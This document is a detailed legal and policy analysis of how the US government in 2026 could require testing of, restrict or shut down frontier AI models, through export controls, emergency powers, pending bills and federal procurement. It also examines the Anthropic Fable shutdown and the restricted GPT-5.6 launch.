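- **Cloud services.** BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

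The department's past guidance on cloud services is particularly awkward for it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if the technology or source code wasn't transferred. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied widely on the three opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. An agency can change how it interprets its own rules, but it is strange to do so in a secret letter to one company.

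In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items. The bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power, so the House also seems to have thought that existing law did not cover remote use. Passage by one chamber does not change the law, and the vote is only suggestive evidence of what the law covers, because legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt.

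The department would most likely reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The copy may gain much of the original's ability. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. The department could argue that if enough answers can reproduce the model, giving access to the answers amounts to releasing the technology.

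The Harvard Law Review piece answers the distillation argument with a comparison to object code. People can laboriously reverse-engineer source code from object code, yet the rule does not treat object code as a deemed export. The distillation argument also fails to justify the breadth of the department's action. It might justify limits on bulk querying or a ban on customers linked to particular laboratories, but the letter covered even a paralegal with one contract, who is not distilling anything.

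Rozenshtein suggests another theory, which avoids the problem of release by treating the model's answers, rather than the model, as the controlled technology. The regulations already control some equipment and software for cyberattacks, and information necessary to develop or use those items counts as technology. If Fable gives a foreign user working instructions for such an attack, the answer might qualify, and the user has clearly received it. This seems the best argument for controlling any part of what Fable does, though it covers only dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use on this theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, a factual question on which the two sides disagreed. The letter also did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build.

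Anthropic could also have argued that Fable was exempt under Section 734.7, which excludes widely disseminated software from the regulations. The Harvard Law Review calls this argument plausible. However, it is hard to reconcile with the argument about release, because Anthropic would be claiming both that Fable was available widely enough to count as published and that no user had ever received it. Lawyers may argue in the alternative, but the exception works much better for an open-weight model, which people can download. Export law is therefore weakest against open-weight models, which are also the hardest for the government to recall.

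Courts might also ask for clearer authority from Congress because the power is so large. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorization for decisions of great economic and political significance. Control over who may use the leading AI models could qualify. The government would answer that this is a matter of national security, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted in a 2025 opinion that the Court has not applied the doctrine in that area.

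Three days after the letter, before its text was public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible". That was a reasonable view of controls on weights or on some outputs. The published text makes the government's case look weaker, because Lutnick chose the broadest version, a worldwide license requirement for the models themselves. No court had tested the theory when the department withdrew the controls, although Mayer Brown reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued.

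Even if its legal basis is weak, the power can still pressure developers to comply. A willful violation of the export statute can bring up to 20 years in prison, and few executives would keep a model online to find out whether BIS had misread its own regulations. The department could also turn a license requirement into a testing requirement by refusing a license until the developer let officials examine the model. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that developers who bypass the June order's process have been put on notice that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict who gets their models.

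BIS could give the power a better legal basis without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests it could publish a control in the export list's category for newly controlled items, with technical criteria for the models BIS is concerned about. Developers would then know in advance which models were covered. The rule would still apply only to exports, so BIS would have to explain why remote use of a model counts as an export.

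### The emergency-powers statute

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which Congress passed in 1977, gives the president wide control over economic dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. It is the legal basis for most American sanctions. Using IEEPA would largely avoid the question of whether remote use counts as an export, because the law covers transactions in property in which a foreign national has an interest, a broader category than exports. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud-based services.

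The president might be able to rely on an existing emergency, which Executive Order 13873 declared in 2019 over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information technology. But as the Harvard Law Review observes, that order was designed for technology coming into the country, and it requires agencies to decide which countries or persons are adversaries. It would be hard to classify every foreigner as an adversary. The president could declare a new emergency, but would still have to explain what foreign threat arises when an American company offers an American product. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

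Congress further limited IEEPA in 1988 with the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using the statute to regulate trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and news. Federal courts relied on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok, since the app's users exchange videos. A developer could argue that a model's answers are informational materials too, and the customer suing over the June 12 directive has raised the point.

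The argument is good but not certain to win. Treasury's rules apply the exemption to materials that already exist, and an AI model writes its answer only after the user asks for it. The exemption also does not cover some exports that the government controls to prevent the spread of weapons or to fight terrorism, and these might include detailed instructions for an attack. A court could well find that the exemption covers a summary of a contract but not working attack code.

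In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court read IEEPA narrowly, holding that it lets the president regulate imports but not impose tariffs. IEEPA might support an order cutting off named Chinese laboratories from American models. It would be a poor basis for a worldwide shutdown, and it gives officials no power over a release to Americans alone.

### Bills in Congress

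None of these laws gives officials a general power to require that an AI model be tested before release, or to block a domestic release because the model failed a test. Rozenshtein concluded in June that Congress would have to create a framework with "meaningful standards and a defined process" if the government wanted to switch models on and off. Anthropic had made a similar request in its statement on the shutdown, saying the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

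The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had signed the June 18 letter to Lutnick, introduced it in July with cosponsors from both parties. The bill would require the largest developers to hire private "independent verification organizations," licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their safety measures. If one of these organizations found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce.

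The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the limits on this power:

- A provisional order would expire after 45 days. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent.
- A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days, although the secretary could renew it on a new finding.
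- The developer could ask for a quick administrative hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court.
- Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

The secretary probably could not have used this power against Fable on the evidence made public. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A jailbreak that turned up minor, previously known vulnerabilities would fall well short of that standard. If Sacks was right about the cyber weapon, the secretary might have met it, but he would have had to put the finding in writing and defend it.

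The bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This seems meant to prevent another June 12 directive. It might not succeed, because Lutnick's letter was based on the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could cite the same risk and argue that the new law did not apply.

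A different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make government testing mandatory. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy an advanced model unless they took part. A year later, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

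Other members have focused on shutting models down. Representative Ted Lieu, who also signed the June 18 letter, sponsors a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to turn off a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Senator John Kennedy planned his own kill switch bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the Senate proposals.

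The proposal with the most powerful backers has no public text. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the terms, which Reuters learned from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers would also owe a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

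Those talks had stalled by the end of September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the parties had no agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the November election. The House had moved further on AI in general but had not passed a testing law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed Obernolte's bill as still before the Energy and Commerce Committee that month.

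No bill creating a federal testing or licensing power had become law by early December 2026. Bills that have not passed both chambers expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

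## How government purchasing can turn a voluntary test into a requirement

Federal agencies have no general power to make a developer submit a model for testing, but they can decline to buy a model the government has not tested. The disclaimer in the June 2026 order concerns licensing and does not limit what agencies may ask of their suppliers. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), a client note from the law firm Jenner & Block, states that companies "can choose when and how to engage" with the review process, but it describes only the order and does not discuss procurement. Tillipman, who runs the government procurement law program at George Washington University, thinks companies that sell to the government will lose much of that choice.

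### Three routes into a contract

The most formal of the three routes she describes is an act of Congress limiting what agencies may buy. Her example is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. A software company with no federal customers has no obligations under Section 508. But vendors found it cheaper to build one accessible product than to keep separate federal and commercial versions, and other large buyers started asking for the same accessibility documentation. Congress could similarly require agencies to buy only frontier models that had completed a government test.

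The president can get a similar result without Congress by announcing a policy in an executive order. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies are run, turns the policy into instructions for agencies, which then write it into their contracts. Permanent terms go in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government-wide rulebook for purchases, or in an agency's supplement to it. Amending the rulebook is slow, so agencies often start with a class deviation, which lets them depart from the usual rules for a whole category of contracts.

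A contracting officer, the official who signs contracts for an agency, can take the least visible route alone. The officer can give credit for government testing in a solicitation, the document that invites companies to make offers. Before signing, the officer must also decide whether the winner is "responsible", meaning able to do the work properly, and might count testing as evidence of that. The main contractor on a project can also demand testing from its suppliers without any instruction from the government.

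Officials have a practical reason to use any of these routes. Most acquisition teams lack the expertise and classified information to judge how good a model is at hacking, and no agency wants to have picked a model that later causes a serious cyber incident. If another part of the government has already examined the model, the buyer can point to that. For a developer, the useful credential is having gone through the process. The developer gains little from the label "covered frontier model", which Tillipman compares to a risk label rather than a seal of approval.

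### How a few points can decide a bid

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs wants an AI system that looks for flaws in hospital software. Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, make offers. The department does not require government testing, but it tells bidders in the solicitation that evaluators will give credit for it under "security assurance". Only Alder has had its model tested by the government.

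| | Maximum | Alder (tested) | Birch (untested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical quality | 50 | 42 | 45 |
| Security assurance | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Past performance | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Price | 20 | 16 | 17 |
| Total | 100 | 84 | 82 |

Alder wins by two points, although Birch offered the better product at a lower price. If five of Alder's points for security came from the government test, Birch would have won 82 to 79 without that credit. Yet nobody required Birch to do anything, and the department could truthfully describe the test as voluntary. (Agencies often use ratings such as "good" and "outstanding" in place of points, with much the same effect.)

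If the department had instead made testing pass/fail, it would have rejected Birch's offer before scoring it. Tillipman calls a pass/fail condition a "floor" and a scoring advantage a "discriminator". She thinks the discriminator is often more powerful at first, because it changes what companies do before anyone announces a mandate. After a loss like this one, Birch would probably submit its next model for testing. Once most serious bidders have done the same, the credit no longer gives any of them an advantage over the others, and an agency can make testing pass/fail without losing a competitor it wants to keep.

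The scoring advantage matters only when offers are close. With 48 points for technical quality instead of 45, Birch would have won 85 to 84. The leading models also differ a good deal, so an agency with a hard problem may prefer the best model even if the government has not tested it.

### How earlier programs became requirements

Section 508 had little force for about 15 years. Congress enacted it in 1986 with little enforcement, then rewrote it in 1998. Detailed standards followed in December 2000, and agencies had to apply them to purchases starting in June 2001. Vendors usually describe their compliance on the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, a form maintained by an industry association. Federal solicitations routinely ask for the form, although it is voluntary in name.

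The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services so that agencies can reuse the results instead of each starting its own review from the beginning. The Office of Management and Budget created it in a memo in December 2011, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. In the 11 years between, no law required cloud companies to apply for authorization, but companies without it had trouble selling to agencies.

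Tillipman uses FedRAMP to show how guidance can become a requirement. The comparison is useful but limited, because OMB instructed agencies in a 2011 memo to use FedRAMP whenever they adopted cloud services, so the program was voluntary only for sellers from the beginning. Section 3 of the June 2026 order contains no comparable instruction about what agencies may buy. The closest provision is in Section 2, which directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help federal agencies, states and infrastructure operators get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

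The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) took the longest. It grades how well defense contractors protect sensitive information, and it grew out of a November 2010 executive order on unclassified information that needs safeguarding. From the end of 2017, contractors that held such information had to meet a set of NIST security standards, but they mostly vouched for their own compliance. The Pentagon published the first version of CMMC in January 2020, simplified it in November 2021 after industry complaints, and began to phase it into contracts in November 2025. Some contractors now need certification from an outside assessor before they can win a contract.

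All three programs became conditions of sale to the government, though no one needed a license to sell software or cloud services to the public. They are weaker evidence that voluntary programs usually become requirements, because Tillipman chose programs that did. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, published in 2014 as voluntary guidance for operators of critical infrastructure, is a counterexample. A 2017 executive order required federal agencies to use it, but most private companies are still free to ignore it.

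The earlier programs also had published requirements, so a company could read them, object to them and work out what compliance would cost. With a classified benchmark, a losing bidder could challenge the solicitation or its score through a bid protest and still never learn what the test measured. Tillipman accepts that the test questions have to be secret, because developers would otherwise train their models to pass, but she objects to keeping the standard secret. She proposes that CAISI publish a common method and accredit outside assessors, and that the NSA supply the classified threat details in an annex.

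### Subcontractors and the False Claims Act

A developer can be subject to federal contract terms without having a federal contract. Suppose a consulting firm sells the Energy Department a tool for searching technical documents, and the tool sends each question to a model on an AI lab's servers. The lab's only customer is the consulting firm. But if the department's contract contains a flow-down clause, the firm must include the duties covered by that clause in its agreements with its suppliers, including the lab. If those duties included government testing, an ordinary business customer would be the one requiring it of the lab.

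A dispute arose in 2026 over how far down the supply chain such duties should go, when the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, wrote a contract clause for large language models. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) found that the June draft covered the entire chain, including developers with no part in the main contract. Nvidia objected that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely agreed. The final version passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

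In the example, the clause would still cover the lab, because the department's questions pass through the lab's servers. If the consulting firm downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own machines, the model's developer would never see the data and would probably fall outside the clause. Such flow-down rules would put most of the pressure on labs that sell access to closed models, which are also the labs the framework is meant to cover.

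The False Claims Act gives contractors a strong reason to take these duties seriously. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for government money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a contractor risks liability if it avoids asking its suppliers difficult questions. A private whistleblower can bring the case and usually keeps between 15 and 30 percent of the recovery.

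Suppose the consulting firm certified that the government had tested every model in its tool, knowing that one had not been tested, and collected $2 million. If a court treated the whole payment as the government's loss, the firm would owe $6 million before penalties. The lab could also be liable if it had lied to the firm about the test. But the act would not punish a lab for openly refusing testing, because the lab would have made no false statement.

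The falsehood must also be material, meaning important enough to affect the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that calling a term a condition of payment does not by itself make the term material. Regularly paying contractors known to have broken a term is strong evidence that it is not material. An agency that wrote testing into its contracts but routinely paid companies it knew had skipped the tests would find the requirement hard to enforce this way.

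### What federal contracts require now

As of early December 2026, no federal solicitation, contract clause or OMB memo appears to have required developers to join the framework or accept CAISI testing. One may have been missed, since agencies issue thousands of solicitations and do not publish all their national security purchases. On the public evidence, Tillipman's argument is still a forecast. She made it on June 23, more than a month before the agencies finished the framework.

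An Energy Department clause on a different subject shows how fast the forecast could come true. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which required agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. That December, OMB told agencies in memo M-26-04 to put these principles into contracts and, according to McCarter & English (2026), to update their procurement policies by March 11, 2026. The Energy Department issued its instruction to contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), on May 8.

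The president's policy thus became a contract term in under ten months. The same interval after the June 2026 order would end in March 2027, so the lack of a testing clause in December is little evidence that one won't come. But the 2025 order directed OMB to write purchasing guidance, and someone in the White House would have to do the same for frontier testing.

The Energy Department's clause makes compliance a "material" requirement, a term used in the False Claims Act, and applies to subcontractors at every tier. Contractors must test their systems for political and other bias and check each year that they still comply. They must also describe, on request, the "pre-deployment red-teaming and adversarial testing" they have done. If a contractor fails to fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment, stop using parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance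 history or terminate the contract. The clause exempts the management and operating contracts under which outside organizations run most of the national laboratories.

None of this obliges a developer to give CAISI access to a model. But the Department of Energy tells its officials that AI systems "need to comply with" several sets of rules, including the guidance in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which was published in January 2023 for voluntary use. This is probably the best existing evidence for the forecast, because NIST, which houses CAISI, wrote a voluntary AI standard and a federal buyer then made it a condition. The requirement is in the instructions to officials, not in the contract clause, so its effect on a particular supplier depends on how officials apply it.

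GSA's new clause gives the government more direct testing rights. The agency's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contracting officers to insert the clause whenever they bought AI capabilities. *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), from the legal blog Subject to Inquiry, noted that this draft would have let the government benchmark a system at any time without revealing its methods. The final text, which Will quotes, lets the government run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". It also lets the government suspend use of the model whenever it likes, while the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem.

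The final clause took effect on October 19 as a class deviation, with a formal rulemaking to follow. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that GSA planned to add the clause on November 6 to its schedule contracts, the standing agreements through which many agencies buy commercial products. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service and requires contractors to report material violations within 72 hours.

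A developer that accepts the clause agrees to let the government test its model on factors the government will choose later. Those factors could include hacking ability, and the quoted wording would not stop GSA from using CAISI's methods. But the clause covers a product that an agency is buying. It does not give the government access to an unreleased model or a say over public release. The immediate consequence of a bad result is that federal employees stop using the product.

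The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed three days after the June order, carries heavier consequences. It requires the heads of defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct that is inconsistent" with the memorandum's AI policies. This includes contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. Agencies may end them for default, which puts the contractor at fault, or for convenience, which lets the government leave without showing a breach if it pays for the work done. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year.

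The memorandum mentions neither CAISI nor the framework. One of its policies calls for "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI systems used in national security work, and the NSA director helps write the standard methods. The director also designates covered frontier models under the June order, so the two sets of tests could easily overlap. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

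Refusing the voluntary review would still be weak grounds for termination. The testing policy directs agencies to check the systems they adopt, and a developer can cooperate fully with those checks while declining to submit other models before release. The White House also told agencies to bring in the most advanced models quickly from several vendors, to close the gap between what the public and national security staff can use. Excluding a leading lab for skipping a voluntary test would work against that instruction.

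CAISI's own link to purchasing is a memorandum of understanding with GSA, announced on March 18, 2026. It supports USAi, a platform on which federal agencies try out and adopt AI systems. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes how CAISI will help with methods for measuring performance, security and functionality, including guidelines for "pre-deployment assessments". GSA's announcement gives the aim as testing systems before agencies use them in real-world settings, so "pre-deployment" refers to agency use, not public release. Neither announcement requires anything of vendors. But under the agreement, the office that tests unreleased models also advises the government's central buyer on how to evaluate models, which would make a testing condition easier to write.

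The labs' behavior does not show whether purchasing pressure is already working. Within days of the June order, OpenAI said it would give the government early access to its covered models, and Anthropic praised the order. Tillipman attributes this partly to their federal business, but she also notes that companies that take part could help write the framework and that cooperation is a good argument against a mandatory law. If the main suppliers already take part, agencies have little need for a contract clause requiring it.

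### What the Procurement Act allows

A president who wanted every agency to demand testing would probably rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act. Congress passed it to give the government an economical and efficient system for buying things, and it lets the president set policies he considers necessary for that purpose. Courts have disagreed about how closely a policy must be tied to economy and efficiency.

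In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington interpreted the president's power over government purchasing broadly. It upheld President Carter's order denying large contracts to companies that broke his guidelines on wages and prices. The court found that the order had a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency because lower prices would probably save the government money.

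President Biden used this power in September 2021 to issue an executive order that led to a rule requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19. The government argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days and finish federal projects on time. Appeals courts in the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits all concluded that the mandate probably exceeded the president's authority under the act. The Sixth Circuit read the act as allowing the president to make the government's own purchasing system more efficient, but not to make contractors' workforces healthier. The Fifth Circuit wanted clearer permission from Congress for such a broad power, and worried that the government's reasoning would let a president regulate employees' health in general.

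The Ninth Circuit disagreed in April 2023, reasoning that the president was acting as a customer and that the link to absenteeism was close enough. Biden withdrew the mandate the next month, and the Ninth Circuit later vacated its decision because the dispute was over. The Supreme Court never ruled on the contractor mandate.

A requirement to test the model an agency is buying would be much easier to defend than the vaccine mandate. Buyers inspect products all the time, and software that can break into networks might expose the agency that runs it. The requirement would also apply to the product, not to the private medical decisions of the seller's workers. Deciding what to inspect before buying is part of running a purchasing system, even under the Sixth Circuit's narrow reading.

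The government would have a harder time defending a rule that any company with a federal contract must submit all its frontier models for testing, including those no agency plans to buy. Suppose a lab sells the Interior Department a translation service. Testing the translation model helps the department get what it pays for. Testing how well an unreleased model finds software flaws helps protect the public, but it has little to do with the quality or price of the translations. The government could answer that a supplier may become unreliable if another of its products causes a disaster, which resembles the argument about absent workers.

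The Procurement Act would not limit Congress, which could pass a new purchasing law. It is also less of an obstacle to a contracting officer acting alone, because agencies have their own authority to describe what they need. But the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 lets an agency include restrictive conditions only as far as its needs justify them. A requirement for NSA cyber testing would be reasonable for a system that patches hospital software, but hard to justify for one that drafts press releases.

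### Contract conditions and the First Amendment

A term that a statute authorizes may still be an unconstitutional condition. Three Supreme Court cases show how that doctrine could apply to testing.

Keen Umbehr hauled trash for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, until the county board ended his contract after he criticized it in public. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing their contracts in retaliation for such speech, though courts must weigh the contractor's free speech interests against the government's interests as a customer. The Court left open whether a company bidding for a new contract has the same protection.

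A lab that lost its federal work after publicly criticizing the framework could therefore make a strong claim, if it could prove that the criticism was the reason. The claim would be weaker if the lab lost work because it did not submit a model, since it would have to show that holding back the model, or releasing it without a test, was itself protected speech.

*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) helps the government. Congress had denied certain federal funds to universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters the same access to students as other employers. Law schools that opposed the military's policy on gay service members said the condition violated their freedom of speech. The Court unanimously held that Congress could have required the access directly without violating the First Amendment, so it could also make it a condition of funding. The law regulated the schools' conduct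 and left them free to criticize the military.

The comparison with a testing condition works only if the government could constitutionally order the test outright. The two seem similar because the developer has to let officials in but may still say what it thinks of them. If the condition also required a developer to wait for permission before publishing, the government would have to show that it could impose that delay by law.

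The developer's best precedent is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had offered money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad, but most recipients had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared that this would alienate the people they were trying to help. The Court struck down the condition as applied to them. It distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the program. It put this condition in the second group because a recipient could not profess opposition to prostitution while spending the program's money and then disown that view elsewhere.

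Under this distinction, an agency could insist on testing the model it buys, much as it could insist on a secure password system. A term requiring the developer to delay every model it offers to anyone would reach well outside the purchase. Even then, the developer would win only if releasing a model counts as speech or the term restricts something else the First Amendment protects. The cases do not protect a company from a condition that only causes expense or delay.

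The government can also reply that a buyer may set its terms and a seller may walk away. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), steel companies challenged the minimum wages that the Labor Department had set for government suppliers. The Supreme Court threw out the case, reasoning that nobody has a right to sell to the government and that the government, like a private business, may choose its suppliers and fix the terms of its purchases. Later statutes gave disappointed bidders more ways to object, but the principle still holds. A developer that dislikes a testing clause can decline the contract and still release its model to everyone else.

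The reply is convincing when the clause concerns only the product for sale. It is weaker when the terms also cover a developer's other products and customers, because the developer must then give up the sale to keep running the rest of its business as before. It also depends on officials not retaliating against a developer that leaves. Tillipman points out that the other labs had recently seen a contract dispute end with the government designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

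## Whether a developer can refuse

A developer that turns down a government test might lose federal sales, among other consequences. Whether it has a real choice depends on whether the law lets it refuse, what the consequences would be, and whether any developer has refused and then released a model anyway. The law does let it refuse, since the June 2026 order places no duty on developers and no statute gives officials a general power to require a test. The evidence on consequences and past refusals is thinner and comes from a handful of releases, nearly all by Anthropic and OpenAI.

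### The objection to wider Mythos access

The White House tried to influence who could use a frontier model before Trump signed the June order. In April 2026, Anthropic was sharing Claude Mythos Preview with about 50 organizations, including the NSA, under a program called Project Glasswing (The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*). It wanted to add roughly 70 companies. The White House told Anthropic that it opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which cites Bloomberg. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story on April 29.

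Officials worried about a powerful hacking tool reaching more users. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the new users and the government, so they were objecting partly as a customer worried about supply. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint" and described the talks about adding organizations as collaborative.

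No law backed the White House's objection to Anthropic expanding access to its Mythos model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the objection, and that the government's leverage was the threat of worsening an already bad relationship. According to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), the two sides had only just begun to repair ties after their dispute over military use of Claude.

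On June 2, Anthropic gave access to 150 more organizations, bringing the total to about 200 (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026)). That was far more than the 120 or so the White House had objected to five weeks earlier. If Anthropic did so without the administration's agreement, this would be the clearest known case of a developer overriding an official objection. The spokesperson's account of the talks makes it more likely that officials had dropped their objection.

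### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 in June, while the June 12 directive was still keeping Anthropic's newest models off the market. The company had been showing the model to officials for about a month when two White House offices, the national cyber director's and the one that handles science and technology policy, asked it to start with a small group of partners approved by the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

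On June 24, Commerce Secretary Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*, drawing on The Information, says Lutnick advised against even a staggered launch until other agencies had signed off.

The source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI said the model was its strongest yet for cybersecurity but rated it below "critical", the top risk level in its internal safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

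OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on June 26. Its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI had sent officials a list. But according to Gizmodo, Altman had told his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer". His version is probably closer to what happened, because the earliest of the withheld government messages naming cleared partners is dated June 25, the day before the launch.

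OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It said that it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending networks. It had accepted the limit as the quickest way to a broad release. Altman called the limited preview "bad news" in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes, and said the company had been planning an open launch. (OpenAI also gave its own uncertainty about misuse as a reason for releasing the model in phases, so it might have staged the launch somewhat in any case.)

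The limit lasted 13 days. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would be available to everyone on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a "green light", and Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the same.

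A White House official disputed this. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that the White House says it neither approved nor disapproved the release.

The official's statement describes the law correctly. But officials had asked for the limit and cleared the customers, and OpenAI waited until they were satisfied. A developer planning its next launch would reasonably pay more attention to those events than to the statement. Altman also told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks. He did not say what they were, but if they affected the model's safeguards, officials influenced the product as well as its launch date.

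### What refusing could cost

OpenAI could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Two weeks earlier, however, Anthropic had been given 90 minutes to take down its models and had not done so by the deadline, and the June 12 directive arrived that same afternoon. Of the cases on record, this comes closest to showing what happens when an American lab refuses an official request.

This episode is an imperfect guide to what would happen if a developer refused a test. Officials were asking Anthropic to withdraw models it had already released because of a reported flaw, and Anthropic had previously cooperated with government testers. The episode shows that refusing the government can harm a company, and that taking part in testing does not protect a company from the same treatment.

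Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days, not much longer than the 13 days that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was restricted. But OpenAI could not have known on June 26 that the controls on Anthropic would end so soon. Anthropic had also lost a product that its customers were already using, which does more damage than a late launch. A lab that refused would also have to consider its federal contracts and the possibility of being designated a supply chain risk, as Anthropic had been.

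Cooperating has drawbacks too, mainly delay. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model from September, after 75 days. At that pace, a review that took the full 13-day limit would take up about a sixth of a model's time as the company's best product, if its successor arrived on schedule. A 30-day review would take up 40 percent, though some of it could overlap with testing the developer would have done anyway.

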